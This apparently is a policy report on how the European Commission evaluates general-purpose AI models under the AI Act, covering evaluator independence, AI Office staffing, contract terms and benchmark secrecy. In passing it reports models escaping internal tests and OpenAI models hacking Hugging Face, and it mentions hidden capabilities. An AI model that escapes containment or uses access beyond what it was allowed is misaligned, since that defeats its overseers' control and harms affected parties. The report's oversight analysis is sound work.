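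The access must suit the evaluation's purpose. It can range from an API to source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that host it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model. The regulation lets it request every level of access that the provider's employees have, and does not limit it to those levels.

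The regulation does not mention a version of the model without safeguards. But it forbids constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and a model that refuses every question about viruses would make this evaluation very difficult. The Commission would be wise to state in its decision which version it wants.

The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This helps keep private test questions from being stored on the provider's servers. But compliance may be hard to check through an API, because the Commission cannot see what happens on those servers. Running the weights on hardware the Commission controls would be safer, but the Commission would then be responsible for protecting them from theft.

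The regulation does not specify who pays for the computing time. A short set of questions would cost very little to run, but an evaluation in which hundreds of agents work for days could be expensive, and a provider might dispute the bill.

### Choosing the Commission's experts

The Commission can carry out an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It can issue a call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list of suitable applicants, from which it can later choose without another competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use public procurement, which appears to cover the contractors from the 2025 tender.

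These experts must meet the same criteria as panel members, including independence from AI providers. When assessing independence, the European Commission must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider earlier appointments to evaluate models on its behalf, though the regulation does not specify whether these count for or against an expert. Each expert declares their interests and must have adequate information security.

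The Commission weighs these factors, and a contract with a provider does not automatically disqualify an expert. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may remove the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This high bar makes sense because a company could otherwise delay an evaluation by challenging one tester after another.

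### Who sees the Commission's results

The Commission does not have to publish the results of an evaluation. If it uses them in preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the provider receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with confidential parts removed. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can normally see the complete file, but they may not share its contents with the provider. This lets the provider challenge a weak test without its engineers seeing the questions.

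The provider's right to see the file does not cover the Commission's internal documents, and the Commission might argue that a private benchmark is one. But a fine would be harder to defend in court if the provider's experts had been unable to check the test behind it. The Commission may therefore have to reveal some test questions to prove its case, and would probably want to replace them afterwards.

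In an emergency, the Commission may be able to act before an evaluation is complete. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. A provider might respond that an implementing regulation is supposed to set out procedure and cannot create such a strong power.

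### Has the Commission opened an evaluation?

Up to early December 2026, the only known enforcement steps are requests for information. If the Commission finds the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, it can evaluate their models for compliance.

The requests do not show whether an evaluation is already under way. The Commission must consult the AI Board before conducting one, but neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires a public announcement. The Commission could also investigate a systemic risk without first finding a company's answers insufficient.

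### Scoring the evaluators

Under the Code, external evaluators must be independent and adequately qualified, but each company decides who meets that description. The AI Office wants to develop a scoring system for this and presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) came out on 12 June and gave experts nine days to apply. Applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations, a strong record of work on AI governance, or both. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended.

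The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports on the workshop. The proposed system scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. They should know the risk, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

Participants asked for clarification of the scoring and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The European Commission's summary describes the feedback as positive, with some questions and concerns, and the full report covers the individual points. The Office replied to these points at the workshop and in writing, describing its answers as current views that may change as the field develops.

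Whoever designs a scoring system for evaluators has to decide whether skill can make up for weak independence. Suppose evaluator A gets nine points out of ten for skill and two for independence, while evaluator B gets five for each. A wins on total points, even though it may be too close to the provider for anyone to trust its findings. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent this, but if the minimum is too high, companies could more easily claim that they found no qualified evaluator.

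The scores would not amount to a licence, because the Code does not require evaluators to have one, but they could strongly influence which evaluators companies choose. Signatories already have to explain their choice of evaluator in the Model Report, and a company that picked one with a low score would find that choice harder to justify. The think tank interface had earlier gone further and called for a clear accreditation scheme run by the Office.

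The organisations best able to comment on the proposal were also likely to be scored under it. An established evaluator could sincerely favour a long track record as a criterion, even though this would keep out newer competitors. The Office needed these organisations' knowledge, but it should also consult universities and smaller groups that did not meet the workshop's entry requirements.

The workshop did not cover the requirements for panel members or for the Commission's own experts under Article 92. An organisation could therefore score well enough to test models for a company and still fail the Commission's independence check.

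### Embedded evaluations

The AI Office plans another online workshop for January 2027, on "embedded" evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, uses the term for evaluations in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

An external evaluator usually receives a nearly finished model and a deadline. An external evaluator embedded in the company could see how it trains a model and uses it internally, and whether staff act on warnings. The summer's incidents, in which models escaped from internal tests, strengthen the case for this arrangement. An embedded team might notice poor containment before a model got out, while a team with only API access to the released version could not.

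The Office has asked for proposals on the practical details:

- Access could extend to training data, monitoring systems, incident records and advance notice of new training methods.
- Evaluators might stay permanently, for a fixed term or for periodic visits.
- A company might have grounds to delay or black out parts of a report, which could then say whether the missing material affects the conclusions.
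- The Office or another body might grade embedded evaluators.

Long stays could also make evaluators less independent. After a year with the same engineers, they may start to see problems as the company does, or hope for a job there. The Office has suggested discussing rotation and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between certain roles.

Under Article 92, the Commission can already demand access similar to that of employees, but only for a particular evaluation and on one of the legal grounds. An embedded team could be in place before a problem appears. But the Code does not expressly require companies to accept such a team, so embedding one will depend on their cooperation unless the rules change.

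### A small pool of evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop advanced models, says few outside organisations can assess these models rigorously and securely. Its members have an interest in this view, since a shortage of evaluators is one of the Code's grounds for releasing a model without an external test. More than 70 organisations attended the AI Office's workshop for evaluators in December 2024, according to the European Commission, but this is weak evidence against the Forum's claim, because they may not all be able to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

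FAR.AI, which leads the CBRN contract and has a co-founder on the scientific panel, is not the only organisation in this small field with more than one role:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, also has a co-founder on the panel. The Office's November call recommends Apollo's principles for embedded evaluations as an example for applicants.
- GovAI is a subcontractor on the Office's CBRN contract, and the same call cites its white paper on embedded evaluations.
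- METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, wrote an example safety framework for developers, based mainly on the Code. If a company adopts it and then hires METR, METR will partly be judging its own ideas. (It gives the framework away free, so it does not depend on any company buying it.)

None of this shows that an organisation has softened a result, but there are good reasons to worry. Evaluators need companies to give them access, and a company that dislikes a critical report can choose another evaluator for its next model. An organisation that helps write the standards may also favour the methods it already uses.

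An evaluator's earlier work on a model can also bias an Article 92 evaluation. Suppose an organisation tests a model before release and finds no serious cyber risk, and six months later the Commission asks it to investigate that same risk. If it now found against the model, it would be admitting that its first test had missed something, so even an honest team would find it hard to approach the question afresh.

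The main reply is that an evaluator's experience matters more than avoiding customers who might create a conflict of interest. Someone who has tested several companies' models knows how capabilities can be hidden and which claims to doubt. An evaluator with no ties to the industry may miss dangers because they lack that experience.

A strict ban would also clash with the Code, which pushes companies to hire external evaluators. Each contract then becomes a possible reason for the Commission not to use that evaluator under Article 92. Suppose 12 organisations can run a serious biological evaluation, and eight of them have worked for an AI company in the past year, including two for the company under investigation. The Commission would have four left if it excluded all eight, and ten if it excluded only those two.

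The narrower exclusion seems better. It excludes people who would have to review their own work, and the Commission can manage ties to other AI companies through declarations and a second team that repeats the most important tests. The current regulation allows this approach but does not require it, since even a recent contract with the company under investigation is only a factor to consider.

The rules are weaker on what evaluators do after their appointment ends. If an outside expert who saw the Commission's file on a provider's behalf joins that provider within three years of the investigation, both the expert and the provider must tell the Commission. The regulation has no equivalent requirement for the Commission's own evaluators. They must stay independent during their appointment and keep what they learned confidential, but the regulation does not stop them from joining the company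 whose model they tested a month after the appointment ends.

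## How much expertise does the Commission hold itself?

The Commission's own staff don't depend on AI companies for work, so they avoid the main conflict of interest that affects outside evaluators. They also decide what to buy from contractors and what to ask the scientific panel.

### Staff numbers

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI Safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply.

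Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. His question followed news of Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find software flaws at scale. Parliament had debated Mythos in May, and one member, Brando Benifei, said the EU needed "equivalent firepower", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

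Virkkunen answered that from August 2026, companies would have to respond to information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models. Until then, access depended on their goodwill. Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's digital department. But access could be slow, judging by the headline of a Euronews article, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

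The total of 140 includes people in units for robotics, health and innovation, so fewer than that enforce the AI Act. Most of the enforcement falls to the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit.

The Office also reached that size later than planned. In May 2024 the Commission announced a staff of 140, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit (Euronews, 2024). *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported that a year later the Office had 100 people and hoped to reach 140 by the end of 2025.

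On 28 July 2026, Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Three days later, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These most recent figures may describe much the same team, so it is unclear how many of the 38 were new.

### The 2026 recruitment call

The Commission wants to hire about 40 more people for enforcement during 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which closed on 8 September, invited applications for four kinds of job:

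| Profile | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| Technology specialist | Build benchmarks, test models, investigate possible infringements |
| Legal officer | Work on cases, guidelines and secondary legislation |
| Operations specialist | Track exchanges with providers, plan meetings, help manage contracts |
| Paralegal | Do legal research, prepare documents, manage case files |

The posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission can postpone or cancel them. It has not announced how many will go to each profile. The technology profile covers ten specialisms, including model evaluation, computing hardware and forecasting. If half the posts went to technologists, each specialism would have two people.

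Successful applicants get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years. The limit guarantees turnover even among staff who want to stay. If people stay for three years on average and each vacancy takes six months to fill, about six of the 40 posts will be empty at any time. A one-year contract also gives specialists reason to start looking for their next job early.

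Only EU citizens can apply for these jobs, and they need a second EU language. A British or American evaluator therefore cannot take one, but can sit on the scientific panel or work for a contractor. Siddhi Pal of the think tank interface said the pool of European AI talent was very small, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Political pressure to balance nationalities among staff shrinks it further.

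EU rules allow the Commission to employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, but doing so can provoke political opposition. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist. Kroet recounts that she withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

The call gives staff grades but no salaries. In autumn 2025, Transformer found recent postings for jobs at the Office that paid between $55,000 and $120,000, with very little tax. That is good pay in most professions, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales made it hard to compete.

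Hiring is also slow. Applicants have to register in a separate database, and the Commission searches its list of candidates whenever a post becomes available. It may then ask them to take a multiple-choice test and attend an interview. Someone who applied in September 2026 could easily hear nothing until well into 2027. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some earlier candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

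Even so, the Office has attracted some strong specialists. Jan Brauner came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. At least two people left the Office for that institute in 2025. The Office cannot match the companies' pay, but it can offer work with legal powers that no company or nonprofit has.

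### Is there a lead scientific adviser?

The Office now has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random. He will support the Office's scientific assessment of GPAI models, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The university announced the appointment around the time enforcement began in August 2026.

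The post had been empty since the Office opened. In June 2024 the Commission expected to fill it that summer or later, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The Commission advertised the post in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but still had not filled it a year later.

In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the think-tank researchers Petropoulos and Reddel had urged the Commission to choose an adviser from outside its own staff. They argued that the adviser would strongly influence hiring, and that the Office would struggle to attract scientists without a well-qualified one. The Commission did choose an outsider, but only after it had hired most of the safety unit.

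The AI Safety unit had no head until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The posts of unit head and lead scientific adviser were therefore both vacant when the Office wrote the €9 million safety tender, and it chose contractors for at least three lots before it had a lead scientific adviser. Its staff included specialists such as Brauner, but no senior scientist to settle disagreements over what to buy.

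The European Commission still listed Abate as a member of the scientific panel after the panel's October meeting. If he is still on the panel, he can vote on an alert to the Office he advises. Panel members may not take instructions from anyone, so it would be better for Abate to leave the panel and for the Commission to replace him with someone from the reserve list.

### The Joint Research Centre

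The JRC, the Commission's science service, has supported work on the AI Act since 2020. It does some research itself, but it too relies on outsiders.

From September 2024 to June 2025, the JRC managed a pool of 15 external experts in close collaboration with the AI Office. The experts advised on the Commission's guidelines for GPAI providers and produced six published studies on questions such as how to set a compute threshold and when a modified model counts as a new one.

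In one of the six, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that the Commission should consider both safety and capability benchmarks when it decides whether a model has systemic risk. Safety benchmarks test for harmful behaviour, while capability benchmarks measure general skill. A very capable model is not necessarily dangerous, and a model with only average scores on general tests could still help with a cyberattack.

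To limit the cost, Vanschoren would reserve the most rigorous safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses. He calls this a "dual trigger".

Screening models before testing them fully could save the Office a lot of money. Suppose it wants to check 40 models and a full test costs €250,000. Testing them all would cost €10 million, more than the 2025 tender. If the Office used a benchmark costing €5,000 per model to choose five for full testing, the total would fall to €1.45 million.

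A capability threshold could screen out the models Vanschoren worries about, those with modest general skills and one dangerous ability. The first round therefore needs to include some safety tests. But many existing ones are narrow, and some use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity tests quite mature and manipulation tests at an early stage, and also wants human experts to do red-teaming.

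The study gives Vanschoren's own view, not the Commission's position. He worked from the third draft of the Code of Practice, before the final version came out.

### How much testing is proportionate?

In February 2026, nine AI Office employees and two from the JRC published a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can give useful information about a risk without overburdening companies. The authors, who included Brauner and Grosse-Holz, wrote in a personal capacity.

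Their answer borrows from the principle of proportionality in EU law, which has three steps, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026). The following example, with invented figures, applies them to four ways of testing whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work:

| Test | Cost | Information about laboratory help |
|---|---|---|
| Biology quiz | €5,000 | Almost none |
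| Expert red-teaming through an API | €60,000 | A good deal |
| Expert red-teaming with the model's weights | €150,000 | About the same |
| Uplift study with novices | €800,000 | The most |

The first step, suitability, is to check whether a test reveals enough about the risk, and the quiz does not. The next step, necessity, is to check whether a less burdensome test would give similar information. Red-teaming with the weights fails this step because red-teaming through the API gives about the same information, costs less, and doesn't require access to the company's most valuable secret.

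The last step is balancing the information a test provides against the burden it imposes. An uplift study might be excessive for a model that gave poor help in red-teaming, but reasonable for one that gave expert-level help.

The paper recommends that researchers who develop evaluations record how effective and burdensome each evaluation is, and compare it with the alternatives. This would also help the Commission in a legal dispute. If a company argued that a request for its model's weights went too far, the Commission would have to explain why API access was not enough.

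Comparing the cost of a test with the information it would provide about a risk will often be difficult, because there is no standard unit for that information. Companies also know their own costs best and have an interest in exaggerating them. If a company claims that a test would take three months of engineering work, the Office needs staff who can tell whether the claim is credible.

### The tests of Chinese models

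In October 2026, EU officials confirmed that ENISA and the JRC were testing Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, citing Politico). ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, said his agency was testing "a couple". Neither body appears to have named the models or published any results.

The JRC's tests are part of a wider study that also covers leading American and European models. A Commission spokesperson said it was looking at the models' capabilities, limitations and risks. But another official said safety and security were not the main focus, so the study is probably not a substitute for an Article 92 evaluation.

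The JRC runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and did not ask their developers for special access. The developers therefore cannot record the questions or slow down the tests. The same approach would not work for the most advanced models from OpenAI or Anthropic without the companies' cooperation or a legal order.

ENISA and the JRC are also building a shared testing platform, due by the end of 2026. It will let organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health try AI tools on mock networks without risking their real systems. The AI Office could perhaps use it for cyber evaluations too, but the Commission has not announced any such plan.

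### Is the Office too small?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people, according to Transformer. Uuk has also called for more staff, given the legal deadlines.

The Commission essentially answers that it has technical staff, help from ENISA and stronger legal powers, and is hiring more people. But it is still far from Voss's target of 200 people across the AI Safety and compliance units. AI Safety has 40 people now. Even if the 38 people announced in July and the 40 planned for 2027 all joined these two units, the total would reach 200 only if the compliance unit already had about 80 people, which would be most of the Office's other staff.

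However, Voss's figure does not prove what the work requires. If the Office received 36 model reports a year and two people spent three weeks on each, the work would take 216 person-weeks, or about five full-time jobs, which a unit of 40 could manage. Investigations are harder to staff. Two investigations with ten people each would occupy half the unit, and in December the Commission was reportedly preparing cases against both OpenAI and Anthropic.

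Some criticism is about how the Office uses its staff. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively. But Reuters reported that OpenAI had told the Commission first. If so, the incident is poor evidence that the Office was too short-staffed to notice.

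### Why a buyer needs its own experts

The AI Office needs staff who understand the work even when it hires contractors, because somebody at the Office has to decide which risks to test for and what result would cause concern. If nobody there can do this, the contractor will in effect write its own instructions, and may favour the methods it already sells.

The Office also has to check contractors' work. Suppose a contractor reports that a model solved 15% of a set of hacking tasks, well below the threshold for concern. An Office specialist repeats 50 of the tasks, lets the model retry failed commands, and finds that it solves 40%. The contractor's test was too weak, but a lawyer or contract manager reading the report would probably not have noticed. These checks matter more because several contractors have business ties to AI companies.

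The Office doesn't need to match every contractor's specialist knowledge. Someone who knows how to evaluate models can check a contractor's method, then ask a panel member or a second contractor about specialist subjects such as virology. But assigning even two people to each of the tender's six lots would take 12 staff, more than a quarter of the safety unit if they all came from there.

The Office's staff also have to be able to use the results at short notice. After a qualified alert, the Office has two weeks to decide what to do. That is too little time to hire a contractor and explain the problem, so staff need to know which existing tests apply and how far to trust them.

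The sociotechnical contract, for example, runs until the end of 2028. If Office staff have run the tests themselves by then, they can test new models and replace questions that have become too easy. Otherwise the Office will own the software but may have to pay the same contractor to run it.

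## Do the contracts build research capacity or buy compliance support?

A contract leaves research capacity behind if people can still use what it produced to answer new questions after the money stops. Four tests help to separate that from compliance support:

- Who owns the tools and data, and can others reuse them?
- Does anyone publish the findings?
- Do the skills stay in the Commission or in European organisations?
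- Can the work answer questions that have nothing to do with enforcing the AI Act?

A contract can build lasting capacity at the AI Office but give researchers elsewhere nothing, as when the Office owns a secret benchmark that it can run without help.

In its 2025 safety tender, the European Commission asked for technical assistance "aimed at supporting the monitoring of compliance". But work that a regulator buys for one purpose can also be useful for others, depending largely on the contract terms.

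### Who owns the tools?

The signed safety contracts do not appear to be public, but the Commission uses standard general conditions for its service contracts and adjusts them in separate special conditions. The European Commission's *ICES* (2025), a contract for scientific advice with the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, shows the usual terms. The AI Office's department refers to the same articles on intellectual property in its tender for chatbots, so the safety contracts probably follow the same model, though their special conditions may differ.

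Under these terms, the EU owns the results. The Commission can modify them, publish them, and share them with other contractors, other EU institutions and public bodies in the member states. The contractor must also deliver them in a form that is practical to modify. For a benchmark, this should mean handing over the questions, marking guide and code as well as the scores.

That is good for the Office. If FAR.AI's team moves on when its lot 1 contract ends, the Office can give the tests to a new contractor without asking permission. It could also lend them to a national authority.

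The contractor is in a weaker position. It needs the Commission's written agreement to use confidential material for anything outside the contract, and the Commission can ask for all copies back. A nonprofit that spent two years writing 500 questions on laboratory work might therefore be unable to use them in its own study or run them for another government.

Ownership of material that existed before the contract is a separate problem. SecureBio, for example, is bringing its Virology Capabilities Test to lot 1. Under the general conditions, the owner keeps the rights to such material and the EU gets a licence to use it. But the special conditions in the ICES contract override this and transfer the rights to the EU "fully and irrevocably". That may be acceptable for advice on fish stocks, but the same terms would give a small evaluator a good reason not to bid if its main asset is a test it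 has already built.

### Who decides what to publish?

The Commission can publish anything it owns, including through open-data portals, but the standard terms do not require it to. The contractor needs written permission to do so. The contractor's duty of confidentiality lasts as long as the information remains confidential, so the material does not automatically become available after a set date.

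The duty is also broad, covering any information or documents "relating to the performance of the contract", which could include a general method the contractor developed during the work. This may be especially awkward for the university academics working on lot 5, since their careers depend on publishing papers.

Apparently nothing has been published, so the tender has so far failed the second test, but the contracts are too recent to show what the Commission will eventually allow.

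### How much secrecy is justified?

The main reason to keep test questions private is that providers could otherwise train their models on them. This can happen by accident, because developers collect huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the questions. On tests of dangerous knowledge, where a low score suggests the model is safer, a provider could also train its model to refuse those exact questions while it still answers slightly different ones.

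Some results are also hazardous to disclose. If a report showed that one model reliably helps novices past a difficult step in growing a virus, an attacker would learn which model to use and what to ask it.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an AI benchmark, and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. It could do this only because the questions were public. If the Office's private tests contain similar errors, the first outsiders to notice may be experts hired by a provider contesting a fine.

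Other researchers also have to repeat work that the EU has already paid for. A university group studying how AI affects laboratory safety would have to build its own risk model, even if the lot 1 team had spent a year on one. Companies must assess the same risks themselves, so they would also benefit from knowing how the Office's contractors do it.

The strongest arguments for secrecy apply to the questions and to a few of the results. They are much weaker for the rest:

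| Material | Reason to keep it private | What the Office could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Strong: models can learn them | A small sample, and old questions after it replaces them |
| Results on dangerous capabilities | Strong for details | Overall findings, possibly after a delay |
| Risk models | Mixed: some steps are sensitive | The general structure, without the sensitive steps |
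| Reporting template | Weak | All of it |
| Software for running tests | Weak, apart from security details | Most or all of the code |

Publishing a sample of the questions can make the private ones more useful. Suppose the Office has 500 questions and releases 50 of them. A year later, a new model gets 80% of the public questions right but 50% of the private ones. If the two sets were equally difficult, the gap is almost certainly too large to be chance, and the model has probably seen the public questions in training. A gap of ten percentage points would be weak evidence of this, because 50 questions are too few to measure a score precisely.

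The reporting template is the easiest case for publication. It would show companies and evaluators what a good report contains, and it includes nothing for a model to memorise. FAR.AI expects to help shape "standardised reporting procedures" for CBRN risks, and a procedure is unlikely to become a standard if only one regulator and its contractors can read it.

### Where do the skills end up?

The Office's staff should learn a good deal from the risk-modelling workshops they hold with the contractors, but they may learn less from the testing. Under the standard terms, the contractor manages its own people, who may not accept direct instructions from the Commission. This stops the Commission from using contractors as disguised employees, but also makes it harder for an Office specialist to learn by running a test alongside the people who designed it.

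A formal handover would help. The safety tender's notice lists workshops, regular briefings and a reporting template, but no training or handover at the end. The full specifications may include either. If not, the Office should ask for both well before the contracts end, while the people who built the tests are still available.

How much the contracts build European capacity outside the Commission varies by lot. The cyber contract pays three French organisations, so the skills should stay in the EU even if the Office loses them. The CBRN contract relies heavily on American and British specialists. Within its team, SecureBio has also worked for the US government and SaferAI for the UK government. The EU is therefore supporting an international group of specialists shared by several governments, which is useful as long as those governments remain on good terms but is not the same as building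 European capacity.

The contracts also give organisations limited security. Either side can end the ICES contract on three months' notice without compensation. If the safety contracts contain the same clause, a nonprofit that hires three people for a three-year project could lose the money for their salaries within three months. Larger contractors can move staff to other work, but a small one may have to let them go.

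### Can the work answer other questions?

Much of what the tender pays for could be useful beyond enforcement. A risk model for cyberattacks could help a hospital network decide what to protect first. Tests repeated on every major model for three years would show how quickly capabilities are growing, which matters to governments deciding how much to spend on defence against them. The usual ownership terms would let the Commission share both.

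The contractors cannot decide to do any of this themselves. Suppose the lot 4 team noticed that models manipulate teenagers more easily than adults. A university group with a grant might change direction and spend a year studying this. The lot 4 team would have to persuade the Office to order a study, and the Office might reasonably prefer to spend the money on a model it is about to investigate.

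The tender is also unlikely to produce much work on how to make models safer. Its briefings cover mitigations, but its main products are risk models and tests. That focus is sensible for a regulator because the Act makes providers responsible for reducing their models' risks, but the EU must then rely on other programmes for research into why models deceive people or how to prevent it.

Horizon Europe funds AI research on a far larger scale than the safety tender, and parts of the AI Office that do not enforce the Act help to manage some of that research. It would therefore be unfair to judge the EU's whole research effort by the tender. The more specific concern is that the people with access to the Office's tests and information work under contracts that give them little freedom to explore.

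### A tender for plain compliance help

The same department has also bought work that is clearly not research. The European Commission's *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots* is a tender for two chatbots. One explains people's rights under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The other helps small companies and start-ups understand the AI Act.

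The AI Act chatbot should help a company work out, for example, whether its recruitment software counts as high-risk and which obligations follow. It must draw only on official EU sources and link to them. The European Commission wants at least 95% of answers to be correct in eight widely used languages and an average of at least 75% across all official EU languages. At the lower target, up to a quarter of answers on average could be wrong, which is a lot for a company relying on them to understand the law.

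The contractor has five months to launch the chatbots and then supports them until month 18. It must collect anonymous statistics about what users ask, so the Commission can see where the law confuses people. That could help the Commission write better guidance, but the project is not expected to produce new findings about AI.

Yet the tender contains unusually good provisions for keeping the system alive after the contractor leaves:

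- The contractor must provide full documentation, a knowledge-transfer session and, if necessary, training.
- It must explain how it has avoided tying the Commission to a single supplier, and the system must work with different language models.
- It must list all the software components it uses and their licences, because the Commission may release the code as open source.

The chatbots would therefore do well on ownership and handover but badly on the fourth test. Conversely, a team could make an important discovery but leave nobody able to continue the work.

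The open-source provision is the most useful for the safety tender. It rests on a 2021 Commission decision about releasing Commission software, which is not specific to chatbots. If the lot 6 contract allows it, the Office could use the same decision to publish the interface for testing agents while keeping the test questions private. Universities could then run their own tests on the same system and compare their results with others'. They would also find bugs at no cost to the Commission.

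In the tender for a chatbot that explains the AI Act, the European Commission prefers European language models where they are suitable, and names Mistral as an example. The chatbot could therefore run on a model from a company that the AI Office supervises. The sum involved is probably too small to influence the Office, but it would be wise to keep the people who manage the contract away from any case against Mistral.

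### A published study with no named author

The study of risk responsibilities in the Code of Practice is a useful test case because anyone can read it. The study, published on 28 October 2026, interprets Commitment 8 of the Code and recommends what companies should do first to comply.

Its method is mostly legal, based on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rules. It concentrates on the first of the commitment's three measures, allocating responsibilities, which it treats as most in need of clarification. The other two measures cover resources and "a healthy risk culture".

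It is not clear who wrote the work. The European Commission's catalogue entry lists the department DG CNECT as author, names no individual writers or contractor, and has no information on how the department commissioned the work. DG CNECT staff may have written it, or the Commission may have paid an outside expert, as the JRC did for its six studies on general-purpose models.

Who wrote the checklist matters because companies may treat it as a guide to what the Office will accept. If it was an outside expert, the catalogue page should include a sentence saying whether that person also advises AI companies on complying with the Code, and whether the Office agrees with the recommendations or only paid for them.

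The study passes the publication test and shows that the Commission is willing to publish work on systemic risk, but its question is entirely about compliance. A study of whether companies with clearly assigned responsibilities have fewer safety incidents would be more useful to researchers, and probably to the Office as well.

### What the auditors found in 2022

Concerns about the Commission's use of outside firms long predate the AI Office. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined the subject in *External consultants at the European Commission* (Special Report 17/2022).

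The Commission signed contracts worth about €3.7 billion with external consultants between 2017 and 2020, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors*. The annual amount rose 22%, from €799 million to €971 million. The auditors did not analyse why, though part of the reason may be that the Commission took on more responsibilities. The safety tender is worth about €3 million a year, or 0.3% of the 2020 figure.

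The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had followed procurement rules when it hired consultants, but had not systematically analysed or documented why it needed outside help (*Väliskonsultantide kasutamine Euroopa Komisjonis*, 2022, Estonian edition). The Commission's main guidelines on the subject covered only evaluations and studies. The auditors also thought that it had done too little to manage the risks of overdependence and conflicts of interest, and that its reporting on consultants was weak.

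François-Roger Cazala, who was responsible for the audit, accepted that outsourcing can be "useful and sometimes necessary", according to the European Court of Auditors. He wanted more transparency about which tasks the Commission can outsource and how it manages the risks.

The Commission accepted all the recommendations. A Greek member of the European Parliament raised the auditors' findings with the Commission in a written question (Papadimoulis, *Important recommendations from the European Court of Auditors*, 2022). On 13 October 2022, the member states' governments approved formal conclusions on the report (Council of the European Union, *Special Report No 17/2022 by the European Court of Auditors*, 2022).

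It is harder to tell how much has changed, because no follow-up on consultants appears to have been published yet. The European Court of Auditors followed up on its 2021 recommendations in its annual report on 2024. On that schedule, it would cover the 2022 recommendations in the report on 2025.

The audit predates the AI Office, so it is not evidence that the Office manages its contractors badly, but it does suggest questions to ask, including about repeat business. Two of the three known teams include a firm that had already worked for the Office on the Code of Practice: Wavestone in lot 2 and Technopolis Group in lot 5, whose new project "builds on" that earlier work. These firms know the rules well, which is an advantage. But if they keep winning because no other firm can get the same experience, the Office will gradually become dependent on them.

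The Office could also publish its reasons for outsourcing each lot. The reason is simple for uplift studies, since the Office has no laboratory and needs one only occasionally. The reason for outsourcing the monitoring of new models and incidents is less obvious, because the Office needs it all year round and doing the work itself would help its staff keep up with the field.

### How the UK does it

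The best-known alternative is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and does much of the work with its own researchers. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million (€76 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff. If the AI Office's safety unit costs €5 million a year, a rough guess for 40 people, that unit and the safety tender together cost about a tenth of AISI's budget.

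The institute also gives grants, which are not part of the safety tender. Its Systemic Safety Grants offered up to £200,000 per project, and the Alignment Project started in July 2025 with more than £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI under control. In both programmes, researchers propose their own questions within a broad theme. The institute has also open-sourced Inspect, its software for running model evaluations, which outside evaluators now use widely. Lot 6 of the EU tender covers a similar kind of tool.

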